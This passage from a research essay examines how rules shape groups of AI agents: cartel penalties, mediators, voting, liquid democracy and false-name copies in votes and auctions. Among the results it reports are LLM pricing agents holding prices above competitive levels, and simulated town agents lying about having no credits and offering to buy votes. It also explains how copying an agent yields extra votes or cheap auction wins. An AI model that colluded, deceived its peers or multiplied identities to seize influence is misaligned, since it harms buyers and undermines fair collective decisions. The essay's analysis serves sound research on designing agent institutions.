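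Garra's experiment is a useful check because it measures prices directly. For one of its penalties, the regulator estimates each firm's accumulated overcharge, multiplies it by a detection probability that rises with prices, and subtracts the result from the firm's profit. The agents see only the lower profit, with no explanation. This penalty follows a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges.

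The table shows the results for the prompt that produced high prices. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Intervention | Average price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages subtracted from profit | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A new seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

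The warning that the market was monitored reduced the index by more than half. Damages reduced it further, even though the agents' notes contained no clear sign that they knew of a regulator. With only seven runs each, the difference between the two could be chance. Prompt rules therefore seem to constrain agents somewhat, depending on the model and the wording, and penalties probably do so more reliably.

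The new seller had the largest effect, although it set random prices around the old competitive level and did not try to undercut anyone. The index already allows for the lower competitive price in a market with three sellers. But a regulator would have to find or create a real business to act as the new seller, and prices below the competitive level may not be a good target.

### Mediators for agents that opt in

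Some groups need help to cooperate rather than penalties for cooperating. In 2009 Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed mediators, third parties to which players may delegate their moves. The mediator sees which players have delegated and then acts for them according to a plan published in advance.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested mediators on language models in four games. In one of them, the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player that delegates alone. One player's payoffs are then as follows.

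| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is at least as good as the alternatives, whatever the other player does. However, a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 whether they delegate or defect, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium and the mediator cannot rule it out.

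The six models in the experiment included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 without a mechanism. It rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts that let players promise each other payments. With mediators, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85, while GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but chose at random to be unpredictable. The researchers then simulated a population in which more successful models spread, and the score with mediators reached 1.00.

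The same mediator could run a nearly perfect cartel. Suppose it sets each firm's output at 3 units if both delegate, and at 4 units for a firm that delegates alone. Against a rival that delegates, a firm gets 18 by delegating and at most 16 by refusing. Once both have delegated, neither can defect, so they can collude in a single round without threatening retaliation. The buyers lose 14 as before. Tewolde and colleagues' games have no outsiders like these buyers, so the high scores show only that mediators help the players.

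### Mediating the choice of agents

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel, makes a related proposal to intervene earlier, when people choose which agents to use. In its example, two parties use agents to bargain over a contract. Each party picks an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Without intervention, both choose the cheap model, the second party adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, but each could then gain by switching.

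If the platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party is slightly worse off.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied the idea to recorded results from bargaining between 13 language models. They calculated that restricting both parties to Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by about 11%. This gain depends on excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, because otherwise both parties might choose it and do worse than with no restriction. Recommending a pair of models, and giving vouchers if both parties follow the recommendation, would raise the combined payoff by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about 10% of the original payoff. Nobody has yet run the mediator with real users.

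### False positives and control of the rules

An enforcer that punishes honest firms weakens the reason to be honest. If it fines competing firms with probability $f$ and colluding ones with probability $p$, the condition for deterrence becomes

$$(p - f)S > 2$$

With $p$ at 0.5 and $f$ at 0.1, a fine above 5 is enough. If $f$ rises to 0.4, the fine must exceed 20, and honest firms then lose at least 8 a round on average, half of their profit.

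The Oracle's signs of collusion can have innocent causes. If a cost rises for everyone, competing firms may all cut output at once. In the two-firm example, honest competitors each make 4 units every round, so their outputs are as equal as those of colluders who each make 3. Agents running on the same model may also act alike without coordinating, as the six bidders did in the earlier auction example.

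Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to keep false positives low, and the system denied 244 suspension requests and carried out only 12. But 81 of the 90 governed runs still received some penalty or warning. About 43 runs ended in the mildest tier found, so at least 34 of those had faced enforcement. The penalties may have corrected the firms, or some firms may not have needed correcting. Running the Oracle on firms programmed to compete would help distinguish between these explanations.

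Because the graph is public, the enforcer cannot invent a penalty or fine a rival's competitor without leaving a record. Most of the control passes to whoever writes the graph. Firms can also use the published thresholds to work out how to stay under them. For example, a firm can regain good standing while it holds up to about 77% of a product's sales. Garra's hidden regulator is harder to game, but a firm that does not know the rule cannot contest a mistake, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the regulator treats everyone alike. One compromise would be to publish the rule and let an independent auditor rerun it on the market's records.

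A mediator's owner could have even more control, because the mediator chooses the moves of everyone who delegates to it. Madmon and Tennenholtz's platform would decide which models people may use, and a company that sells models could use it to restrict people to its own products and present this as a benefit to them. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can disadvantage developers and tool makers outside the game, and suggest modeling those parties too. Tewolde and colleagues let the players design the mediators themselves. Each agent proposed a plan, all the agents voted, and any agent could still refuse to delegate to the winner. This keeps the mediator under the players' control, but in the quantity game two firms would choose the terms of their own cartel and the buyers would have no vote.

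## Votes and delegated votes

Tewolde and colleagues' agents voted on the terms of a single game. A self-governing community votes repeatedly, and the result of one vote can determine who takes part in the next. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town in which ten language-model agents live under laws they pass themselves. Emergence AI, the company where the researchers work, ran the town for 15 days with each of five populations.

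### Five populations under one voting rule

An agent in this town dies if its energy runs out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents present their recent achievements, and the group votes on who deserves a grant. Agents can also propose laws, new tools, transfers of credits or the removal of an agent. A proposal passes as soon as 70% of all agents support it. The proposer automatically counts as a supporter, so in a group of ten, a proposal needs six more votes.

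Four populations each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. Most of the figures below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own report. The number of Gemini survivors and the GPT-5-mini voting record come from the paper. "Crimes" here means punches, thefts and arson.

| Population | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes on proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
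| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about 4 days) | 183 | 55–85% in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | None |

The paper gives different figures for the mixed population, with 237 crimes and an approval rate near or below 55%. It also describes the Grok agents' approval as high. Emergence AI ran each population several times, but doesn't say how many, and reports one representative run of each, so the two accounts may draw on different runs. In the paper's account, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. With so few agents and one reported run, a different pair could have produced very different results.

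The experiment varied the model and kept the voting rule the same, so it can show that populations of different models behave differently under a 70% rule, but not what effect the rule has. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) instead holds the agents' identities, preferences and payoff instructions fixed, changes the rules by which they interact, and finds that the collective outcome can change.

A fixed percentage threshold can become a requirement for unanimity as voters die. Seventy per cent of three agents is 2.1, so if only living agents count, the last three members of the mixed population all had to agree.

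Deaths also distort the figures for inequality. Among survivors, the Gini coefficient of credits was 0.48 in the Claude world, 0.51 in the Gemini world and 0.59 in the mixed world. If the seven dead agents are counted as holding nothing, the mixed world's coefficient rises to 0.88, close to the maximum of 0.9 for ten agents.

### Agreement or deference

Emergence AI suggests that the Claude agents' 98% approval rate reflects rubber-stamping. The rate covers only the votes that agents cast. If the 332 votes exclude the proposers' automatic ones, an average of 5.7 of the nine other agents voted on each proposal. About 325 of these votes were in favour. Votes in favour were therefore 62% of the votes those agents could have cast, and votes against were about 1%. The views of the agents that did not vote are unknown.

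Some votes are missing because voting ends once the sixth supporter votes. Opponents also had little reason to vote, since the threshold counts all agents and not voting has the same effect as voting against. But early closing cannot explain why there were so few votes against. If one of the nine agents had opposed every proposal and the agents had voted in random order, about 10% of the recorded votes would have been against.

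The agents may have agreed with one another. They all ran on the same model, and an agent that can predict what the others will support has no reason to propose anything else. Their prompts told them to weigh pros and cons and not to vote for everything.

The town's economy also gave agents reasons to support one another's proposals, whatever they thought of them. Each agent needed its peers' votes to win grants, and getting a proposal accepted replenished its "influence", one of the needs it had to maintain. An agent that opposed its neighbours' proposals risked losing their support later. Akkil and colleagues looked for explicit vote-buying and found about 25 offers in the Grok world alone. When they checked the records, they could confirm only two deals across all five worlds. One was an exchange of votes without payment, and in the other the recipient returned the credits. But this check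 would miss agents that supported each other without saying so.

High approval does not mean that the agents were honest with each other. The Claude world had no crimes, but it had more verified cases than any other world, 18, in which an agent falsely claimed to have no credits while asking others for some.

A better test of deference would introduce proposals that clearly harm most voters and compare public and secret ballots. Rehm's experiment suggests that language models can vote proposals down, since its agents rejected nearly all the laws whose previews named agents to remove. But Emergence AI reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

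### Experiments that change the voting rule

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared seven ways for three agents to settle on an answer to a test question. All three agents ran on the same small model, Llama 3 8B, but played different experts. Under the four voting rules, the agents discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers. Depending on the rule, each agent voted for one answer, ranked the answers, approved as many as it liked, or divided up to 25 points among them (cumulative voting). Under the three consensus rules, the discussion ended as soon as enough agents agreed.

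The table shows average percentage scores. The first column combines three tests of knowledge. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, StrategyQA tests multi-step reasoning, and MuSR consists of long murder mysteries.

| Decision rule | Knowledge | SQuAD 2.0 | StrategyQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reasoning step by step | 38.4 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 29.5 |
| Simple vote | 38.6 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
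| Ranked vote | 36.5 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| Cumulative vote | 37.4 | 55.8 | 61.2 | 56.8 |
| Approval vote | 34.5 | 46.5 | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Majority consensus | 40.6 | 43.1 | 59.9 | 27.8 |
| 66% consensus | 40.2 | 44.4 | 56.4 | 29.3 |
| Unanimous consensus | 40.2 | 43.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that voting works better for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks. The advantage of voting comes almost entirely from SQuAD and MuSR, since the two kinds of rule did about equally well on StrategyQA. Voting groups also had much more discussion to draw on, averaging 3.4 rounds to the consensus groups' 1.4, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule.

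Small differences in the table probably mean little. With three agents, a majority and a 66% consensus both require two agents to agree, so those two rows should describe the same rule, yet their StrategyQA scores differ by 3.5 points. By that standard, the simple, ranked and cumulative votes are hard to tell apart.

Approval voting did stand out, failing to produce a decision in 59% of cases. The agents often approved every answer, which led to ties. This is a reason to suspect deference in the Claude world too, although Llama 3 8B is a different and much weaker model. Such ties can also concentrate control. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a similar system in which the first agent's answer wins if the group has not decided by the last round, so the first agent in effect decides alone if everyone approves everything.

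The voting rule matters less when voters largely agree on the best option. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) simulated a referendum with 77 agents, each representing a community in Chicago. The same policy won whether agents ranked five options, approved five, or approved as many as they liked, although the last method spread votes over more policies.

### Voting weight and voting power

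When voters have different numbers of votes, their influence can differ greatly from their share of the votes. The usual measure of influence is the Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who proposed it in 1965. A group of voters wins if its combined weight reaches a quota, and a voter is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without that voter. A voter's index is the number of winning groups to which the voter is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters.

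In the first section's example, agents with 49, 49 and 2 credits had equal power because any two of them formed a majority. The index also assigns them equal power, since each agent is critical in two winning pairs and none is critical when all three vote together.

| Weights | Quota | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 51 | 1/3 each |
| 49, 49, 2 | 70 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 51, 47, 2 | 51 | 1, 0, 0 |
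| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 0.61 for the first, 0.065 for each of the others |

In the second row, a higher quota leaves the smallest voter with no power, although higher quotas are often meant to protect minorities. In the third, a shift of two votes turns one of three equal voters into a dictator. The last row is the most relevant to delegation. An agent that votes for itself and three others holds 40% of the votes but 61% of the power, because it can win with any two of the other six voters. Those six can win without it only if they all agree.

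The index treats every combination of voters as equally likely, so it measures the opportunities a rule creates, not which alliances form. For example, the three workers in the election run by Karten and colleagues had equal power by this measure, but two of them allied against the third.

### Delegating to better-informed voters

Under delegated voting, often called liquid democracy, each participant can either vote or hand its vote to another participant. The recipient can pass that vote on, along with any others it has received. If B and C delegate to A, and D delegates to C, then A casts four votes. Participants can withdraw their delegation at any time.

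Delegation is attractive because poorly informed voters can rely on better-informed ones without giving up their votes permanently. Whether this makes decisions more accurate depends on how many delegates share the votes. Suppose 101 voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Their errors largely cancel out, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one voter who is right 80% of the time, the group is right only 80% of the time.

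The following table shows what happens if they divide their votes as evenly as possible among several such delegates, who also err independently.

| Number of delegates | Votes each one casts | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 33 or 34 | 89.6% |
| 5 | 20 or 21 | 94.2% |
| 9 | 11 or 12 | 98.0% |
| 21 | 4 or 5 | 99.9% |

Nine good delegates are about as reliable as the whole electorate, and 21 are more reliable. Even one delegate helps when ordinary voters are usually wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, far less often than a single delegate who is right 80% of the time.

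Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether any delegation rule can secure such improvements without risking serious losses. They define the gain of a rule $M$ on a network of voters $G$ as

$$\text{gain}(M,G) = P^M(G) - P^D(G)$$

where $P^M$ is the chance of a correct decision with delegation and $P^D$ is the chance when everyone votes directly. They require two properties. "Positive gain" means that, at every sufficiently large size, there is some network on which the gain exceeds a fixed amount. "Do no harm" means that any loss shrinks to zero as networks grow, whatever the network looks like.

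Kahng and colleagues proved that no local rule has both properties. A rule is local if each voter's choice depends only on which voters it knows and which of them are better informed. The result holds even when voters delegate only to others who are more accurate by at least a certain margin. In the proof, they show how to construct, for any local rule that sometimes helps, a network on which it sends a great many votes to a few voters. The voters cannot prevent this because none of them can see how many votes a delegate already has.

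The theorem concerns the worst possible network, and delegation may do much less harm in an actual one. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) shows that, with high probability, delegation does no harm if two conditions hold. The largest share of votes held by any one delegate must shrink towards zero as the group grows, and delegation must raise the average accuracy behind each vote by at least a fixed amount.

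Kahng and colleagues also found a rule that has both properties under mild assumptions about voters' accuracy. It caps how many votes anyone can receive, which requires a central program with access to the whole network.

### Naming two delegates

A cap on the number of votes a delegate can hold is easy to evade, since a voter whose chosen delegate has reached the cap can copy that delegate's ballot. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary method in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018). Each delegator names several others it trusts, and a program picks one of them to keep the largest number of votes held by any delegate as small as possible.

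To see how much this helps, they modelled a group that grows one agent at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability $d$ and otherwise votes itself. In the simplest version, it picks a delegate at random from the agents already there. If $S_t$ is the number of votes that the first agent casts once the group has $t$ members, a new delegation reaches that agent with probability $S_t/t$. On average, therefore,

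$$E[S_{t+1}] = \left(1+\frac{d}{t}\right)E[S_t]$$

The first agent's average number of votes grows roughly like $t^d$. If half of all newcomers delegate, it casts about 113 votes on average in a group of 10,000, and about 1,130 in a group of a million. It needs no special skill to get these votes, because arriving early gives delegations more time to reach it.

If each delegator instead names two agents at random, and the program sends the vote wherever it currently adds to the smaller pile, the heaviest weight is, with high probability, only

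$$\log_2 \log t + \Theta(1)$$

The second term stays bounded as the group grows. The first term is about 3.2 for 10,000 agents and 3.8 for a million. The improvement is so large because a heavy delegate gains a vote only when the alternative is at least as heavy. If one option in ten leads to a heavy delegate, both options do only one time in a hundred.

Finding the best assignment for an arbitrary network is computationally hard. A fast algorithm is guaranteed to keep the heaviest weight within a factor of $1+\log|V|$ of the optimum, where $|V|$ is the number of agents that vote directly. In simulations, choosing the lighter of the two named delegates did almost as well as the optimum. Choosing between them at random was about as bad as letting agents name only one delegate, and letting them name more than two brought little further benefit.

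The bound assumes that delegators choose at random, but real delegators probably prefer well-known delegates. In the simulations, naming two delegates still helped considerably when an agent's chance of being chosen rose in proportion to its popularity. When the chance rose with the square of popularity, the benefit disappeared, because 99% of delegators named the same agent twice. Agents that share a model and see the same track records might come close to this extreme, since they would tend to rank the candidates alike.

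### Concentration in a real delegated system

The best-known real example comes from the German Pirate Party, which adopted a delegated voting platform called LiquidFeedback in 2010. At its peak, the platform had more than 10,000 active users. Kling and colleagues studied daily data from 2010 to 2013 and, as Gölz and colleagues summarise, found that most members received no delegations while a few "super-voters" accumulated enormous weight, in a distribution that resembled a power law. Over time, the network came to look like a few super-voters connected to ordinary members. According to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, one member's vote was "like a decree", though he held no party office.

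Kling and colleagues also found that super-voters did not fully use their power and often voted with the majority. But many users questioned whether the system was democratic and stopped taking part. Gölz and colleagues could not test their method on this network because the party's privacy officer could not share the data.

Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) note in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* that some blockchain organisations now also use delegated voting. Their members often have one vote per token they own, so voting weight can come from money as well as trust. This removes an important safeguard, because members who dislike how a super-voter behaves can withdraw their delegations but not the tokens the super-voter has bought.

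### Votes that share an error

The calculations above assume that voters make independent mistakes, but agents running on the same model share its training and tend to make the same mistakes. Asking one model 101 times can average out random errors, but it cannot correct an error that every copy makes.

Suppose the 101 voters are still each right 60% of the time, but they err independently on only half of all questions and all give the same answer on the other half. The majority is then right 98% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, or 79% overall. The single delegate with 80% accuracy, who was worse than a direct vote when all errors were independent, is now slightly better.

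If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two voters' correctness, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would among

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. In this example $\rho$ is 0.5, so 101 votes amount to about two. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to about nine. Correlation also changes who has power. In the earlier example of one agent with four votes and six agents with one each, the large voter had 61% of the power. But if the six smaller agents share a model and always agree, they win every vote and the large voter has no power at all.

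Kaesberg and colleagues' results suggest that even copies of one model have some independence worth protecting. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds of discussion before the vote. Scores improved by up to 3.3% when each agent drafted its own answer before seeing the others', and by up to 7.4% with a method that limited communication. Mixing models may increase independence further, though the mixed population in Emergence World shows that a group with more disagreement can still govern itself badly.

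Gilbert and colleagues analyse a case in which voters delegate first and then all see the same public report, which may be misleading. They prove that delegating to whoever is most accurate on average can then do serious harm. Suppose 900 generalists are right 60% of the time whatever the report says, while 101 specialists are right 95% of the time after a sound report and 30% of the time after a misleading one. If the two kinds of report are equally likely, the specialists are right 62.5% of the time, so the generalists delegate to them.

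Each specialist casts only about ten of the 1,001 votes, so no single agent has much weight. But with delegation, the group is almost always right after a sound report and almost always wrong after a misleading one, so its overall accuracy is about 50%. If everyone had voted directly, the majority would almost always have been right in both cases. A group made up entirely of these specialists, however, would do better to delegate to several generalists, even though the generalists are less accurate on average.

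Gilbert and colleagues propose three remedies. The safest is to delegate only to voters who are better after either kind of report. In the example, nobody would then delegate to the specialists. But few delegations may remain when different voters do well in different circumstances. The second rule therefore also allows delegates who are clearly better in one case and only slightly worse in the other. The third allows votes to pass along chains of agents whose combined effect is an improvement in both cases, but it requires extra rounds of communication.

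All three rules assume that each voter knows how its neighbours compare with it in each case. Gilbert and colleagues do not specify how voters would learn this, but suggest that a reputation or certification service could supply the ratings. Whoever ran that service could influence a large number of votes, even without voting.

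## Votes, budgets and bids when agents can be copied

The calculations in the previous section assumed a fixed list of voters. An owner of software agents can lengthen that list by copying an agent, so somebody has to decide whether a copy counts as a new participant. Gurney and Morstatter describe three answers and run each in the same simulation.

### One copy under three sets of rules

Their agents sell route planning. Copying an agent's planning skill costs almost nothing, but the computing power needed to use it remains scarce.

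In an ordinary market, the copy becomes a new supplier. It owns its skill, takes on tasks in its own name and keeps what it earns. Under a licensing rule, copying adds capacity without adding a participant. A temporary program with no account uses the copied skill for one task and then disappears, and the original owner collects the pay. Under a succession rule, the copy joins the original's family and inherits its commitment to serve customers, but not its money. Members share a single duty to complete each task assigned to the family. Whichever member does the work receives the pay and releases the others from that duty.

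The simulation has 16 founding suppliers, 16 exact copies of their planners, and eight customers. The customers post 64 tasks, which compete for four compute slots. The agents completed all 64 tasks under every set of rules, with identical routes and finishing times. The market and succession each ended with 40 participants, while licensing ended with 24, plus the 64 temporary programs.

These counts would matter if the participants governed themselves. Suppose each had one vote and a proposal needed 70% of all votes, as in Emergence World. With 40 participants, the suppliers and their copies would hold 32 votes and could pass any proposal. With 24, the suppliers would hold 16 votes, one fewer than the 17 needed.

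The simulation has no votes and omits most of the factors that would make one rule better than another. Every task succeeded, so no family was held responsible for undone work. The founders began with empty accounts, so the rule that successors inherit no money had no effect. Gurney and Morstatter state that their results have no bearing on efficiency or incentives.

### What extra names buy

False-name manipulation means taking part under several identities to gain an advantage, and how well it works depends on the rule. In the first three rows of this table, an owner who starts with one of six agents adds five copies of it.

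| Rule | Under one name | Under several names |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per agent | 1 of 6 votes | 6 of 11 votes |
| 100 credits per agent | 100 of 600 credits | 600 of 1,100 credits |
| Daily lottery for three tasks | 0.5 tasks a day on average | 1.6 tasks a day on average |
| Quadratic voting, 100 credits in total | 10 votes | 20 votes under four names |
| Proportional bidding, 30 credits against 70 | 30% of the resource | 30% of the resource |

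Five copies of an agent are enough for a majority of the votes, and also for most of the money if each agent receives an equal budget. It therefore matters whether Dworkin's equal budgets go to agents or to the people behind them.

Quadratic voting lets people spend more credits on the issues they care about most, but charges $v^2$ credits for $v$ votes so that influence becomes steadily more expensive. The tenth vote costs 19 credits. An owner who divides 100 credits among four names buys five votes with each, and the most expensive of those costs only 9. With $n$ names and $B$ credits in total, the owner gets

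$$n\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}} = \sqrt{nB}$$

votes. A hundred names turn 100 credits into 100 votes, and the rising price has disappeared. If each name also comes with its own 100 credits, four names buy 40 votes.

Proportional bidding, as in the Kelly mechanism, is unaffected by copying because a participant's share depends only on the sum of its bids. Extra names still help if the designer gives each one money to bid with.

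These figures assume that all the copies work for the same end. Copies of one model do tend to vote alike, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that they can also be rivals. An agent that wants users to get help, no matter from whom, can trust an exact copy of itself, but an agent that wants to be the one that helps will compete with its copy for the same resources. Different prompts can also make copies compete, for example if one has to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen with the same money. An owner who writes all the prompts can probably avoid most such conflicts.

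### Two names in an auction for two items

In a second-price auction for one item, bidding under an extra name doesn't help a bidder. The extra bid either changes nothing or becomes the second-highest bid and raises the price the bidder pays. Auctions for several items offer less protection against extra names.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to such cases. Bidders state what each item and each combination is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value, $W$. Each winner $i$ then pays what its presence costs the other bidders:

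$$p_i = W_{-i} - (W - v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the winner's stated value for what it receives, and $W_{-i}$ is the highest total that the others could have reached without the winner. If each bidder uses only one name, honest bidding is a best strategy.

In an auction of two items, one agent bids 10 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. Another agent values each item at 6, and its result depends on how it enters the auction.

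| Entry | Total payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| One name, bidding 12 for the pair | 10 | 2 |
| Two names, each bidding 6 for one item | 8 | 4 |
| Two names, each bidding 10 for one item | 0 | 12 |

Under one name, the bidder deprives the rival of 10 and so pays 10. Under two names, the auctioneer sees two small bidders and calculates a payment for each. If one of the names were absent, the other participants could get a total of 10. With that name present, they get 6, so each name pays 4 and the bidder pays 8 in total. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) demonstrated this weakness with slightly different numbers.

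The last row of the table follows from the same formula but shows a more damaging case. If each name bids 10, neither appears to cost the others anything, so the bidder pays nothing. A bidder that values each item at only 1 could use this trick to take the pair from a rival that values it at 10. The bidder would need to be fairly sure of the rival's bid, because if the rival bid 15, each name would pay 5, a total of 10 for items worth 2.

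*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) notes that false names can also backfire when the bids are honest. Suppose the rival needs only one item, and either would be worth 5 to it. Under one name, the bidder wins both items and pays 5. Under two names, the bidder pays 10 in total, because the auction charges each name 5 for keeping the rival from winning an item.

Splitting a bid is therefore profitable when rivals need the items together, but not when one item can replace another. Yokoo and colleagues prove that the VCG auction is safe from bid splitting if a new bidder always adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. Auctions of identical units meet this condition if each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves a related result that depends only on the other bidders' combined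 valuation. An auction of interchangeable processor-hours could meet these conditions, but probably not if some jobs need eight processors at once.

No other payment rule can remove the problem entirely. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for combinations of items is both false-name-proof (extra names never help) and always efficient. Their argument works with the numbers above:

1. Suppose such an auction exists, and two separate bidders each want one item at 6 while the rival bids 10 for the pair. The two small bidders must win, because 12 is more than 10.
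2. Either of them would still win if it claimed a value just above 4, and it would never have to pay more than it claimed. An honest small bidder therefore cannot pay more than 4, or it would do better to lie.
3. One bidder who values each item at 6 could pose as these two, so it must not pay more than 8 for the pair.
4. A bidder who values each item at 4.5 could then claim 6, win the pair for at most 8 and gain at least 1. But the rival values the pair at 10, and this bidder values it at only 9, so the auction either rewards lying or is inefficient.

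The loss can be large. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of $m$ items can guarantee at most $2/(m+1)$ of the best possible value. That is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine. A simple way to resist false names is to sell everything as a single bundle at the second-highest bid. In the case with two small bidders, the rival would then win and the auction would lose 2 of the possible 12 units of value. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), also by Yokoo and colleagues, offers a more flexible design that did better than the single bundle in simulations, though it does not guarantee efficiency either.

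### Voting rules that ignore copies

A voting rule has to give up far more to resist copies. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, considers rules that treat all options alike and never reward a voter for abstaining or casting extra votes. He proves that every such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability, and otherwise draws two options at random and chooses between them. If every vote prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If the votes disagree, a coin flip decides.

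With two options, a vote of 100 to 1 is decided by a coin toss. With more than two, an option that everyone ranks first can still lose. If there are ten options, only a fifth of the possible pairs include it, so it wins at most 20% of the time.

Repeating a vote must not help the voter, because agents would then gain by copying themselves, and it must not hurt the voter, because a second person with the same opinion would then do better not to vote. The rule must therefore give the same result for a hundred identical votes as for one.

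*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) uses this argument to study a weaker requirement that rules out only gains from repeating the same vote. Its example is a person who keeps refreshing a web page to vote again, but exact copies of an agent would behave in much the same way. If voters may rank the options in any order, no rule without randomness meets even this requirement while also treating all options alike and never rewarding abstention.

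Some non-random rules make copies useless when a group votes on a list of separate items and nobody's opinion of one item depends on the others. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite earlier work showing that, if such rules must also be strategyproof and allow every outcome, each item needs either one vote or everybody's vote to pass. A single participant can therefore push an item through or block it, depending on which threshold applies.

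### A price for each identity

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, study two options when each voter's first vote is free and every further vote costs $c$, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth. If option A leads by $x_A$ votes to $x_B$ and both have some support, the best false-name-proof rule chooses A with probability

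$$\min\left(1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\right)$$

An extra vote costs $c$ and raises the chance of winning by at most $c$, so it is never worth more than it costs. With $c$ at 0.15, a lead of three votes wins 95% of the time and a lead of four always wins. Close results become rare as the number of voters grows, so in a large group this rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

Voters who share the cost of extra votes can defeat this rule. In a 2–2 tie with $c$ at 0.15, the two supporters of A can each buy one more vote. This raises A's chance from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such coalitions, but it responds much less to votes. If $c$ is 0.1 and each voter prefers A with a probability between one third and two thirds, that rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large groups.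 This is a serious weakness for AI agents because a fleet with one owner is already a coalition.

The cost of a new identity must also rise with the stakes. If it is \$1 and winning is worth \$100, $c$ is only 0.01 and an option needs a lead of 50 votes to be certain of winning. In Zhang and Shang's economy, the daily charge of 3 units of energy applies to every copy. Under a lottery for three tasks, an owner that adds a copy to a group of six raises its expected share from 0.5 to 0.86 tasks a day. At the success rate those agents achieved, the extra work would bring in about 0.6 units, so the copy would not cover its charge. If agents solved every task, the extra work would bring in 8.3 units, and every owner would have a reason to copy.

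Wagman and Conitzer suggest solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, as one possible barrier to duplicates. Capable agents can probably do such tasks easily, so a designer would need to require money or compute instead. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* assumes that such barriers limit duplicates but don't eliminate them, and argues that the designer should also want a statistical way to judge whether the result was correct.

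The issuer sets the price of each identity and so determines how much influence participants can buy. A low price favours whoever has the most to gain, but a high price on every identity, including the first, would exclude poor participants. The issuer may also profit from selling more identities, which gives it a reason to keep the price low.

### Identities tied to people

If a system could verify that every voter was a different person, as Chandra and colleagues' compute licences require, it could keep ordinary majority voting. But Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, expect that organisations that want many users will avoid burdensome checks, and think combining several methods is more promising.

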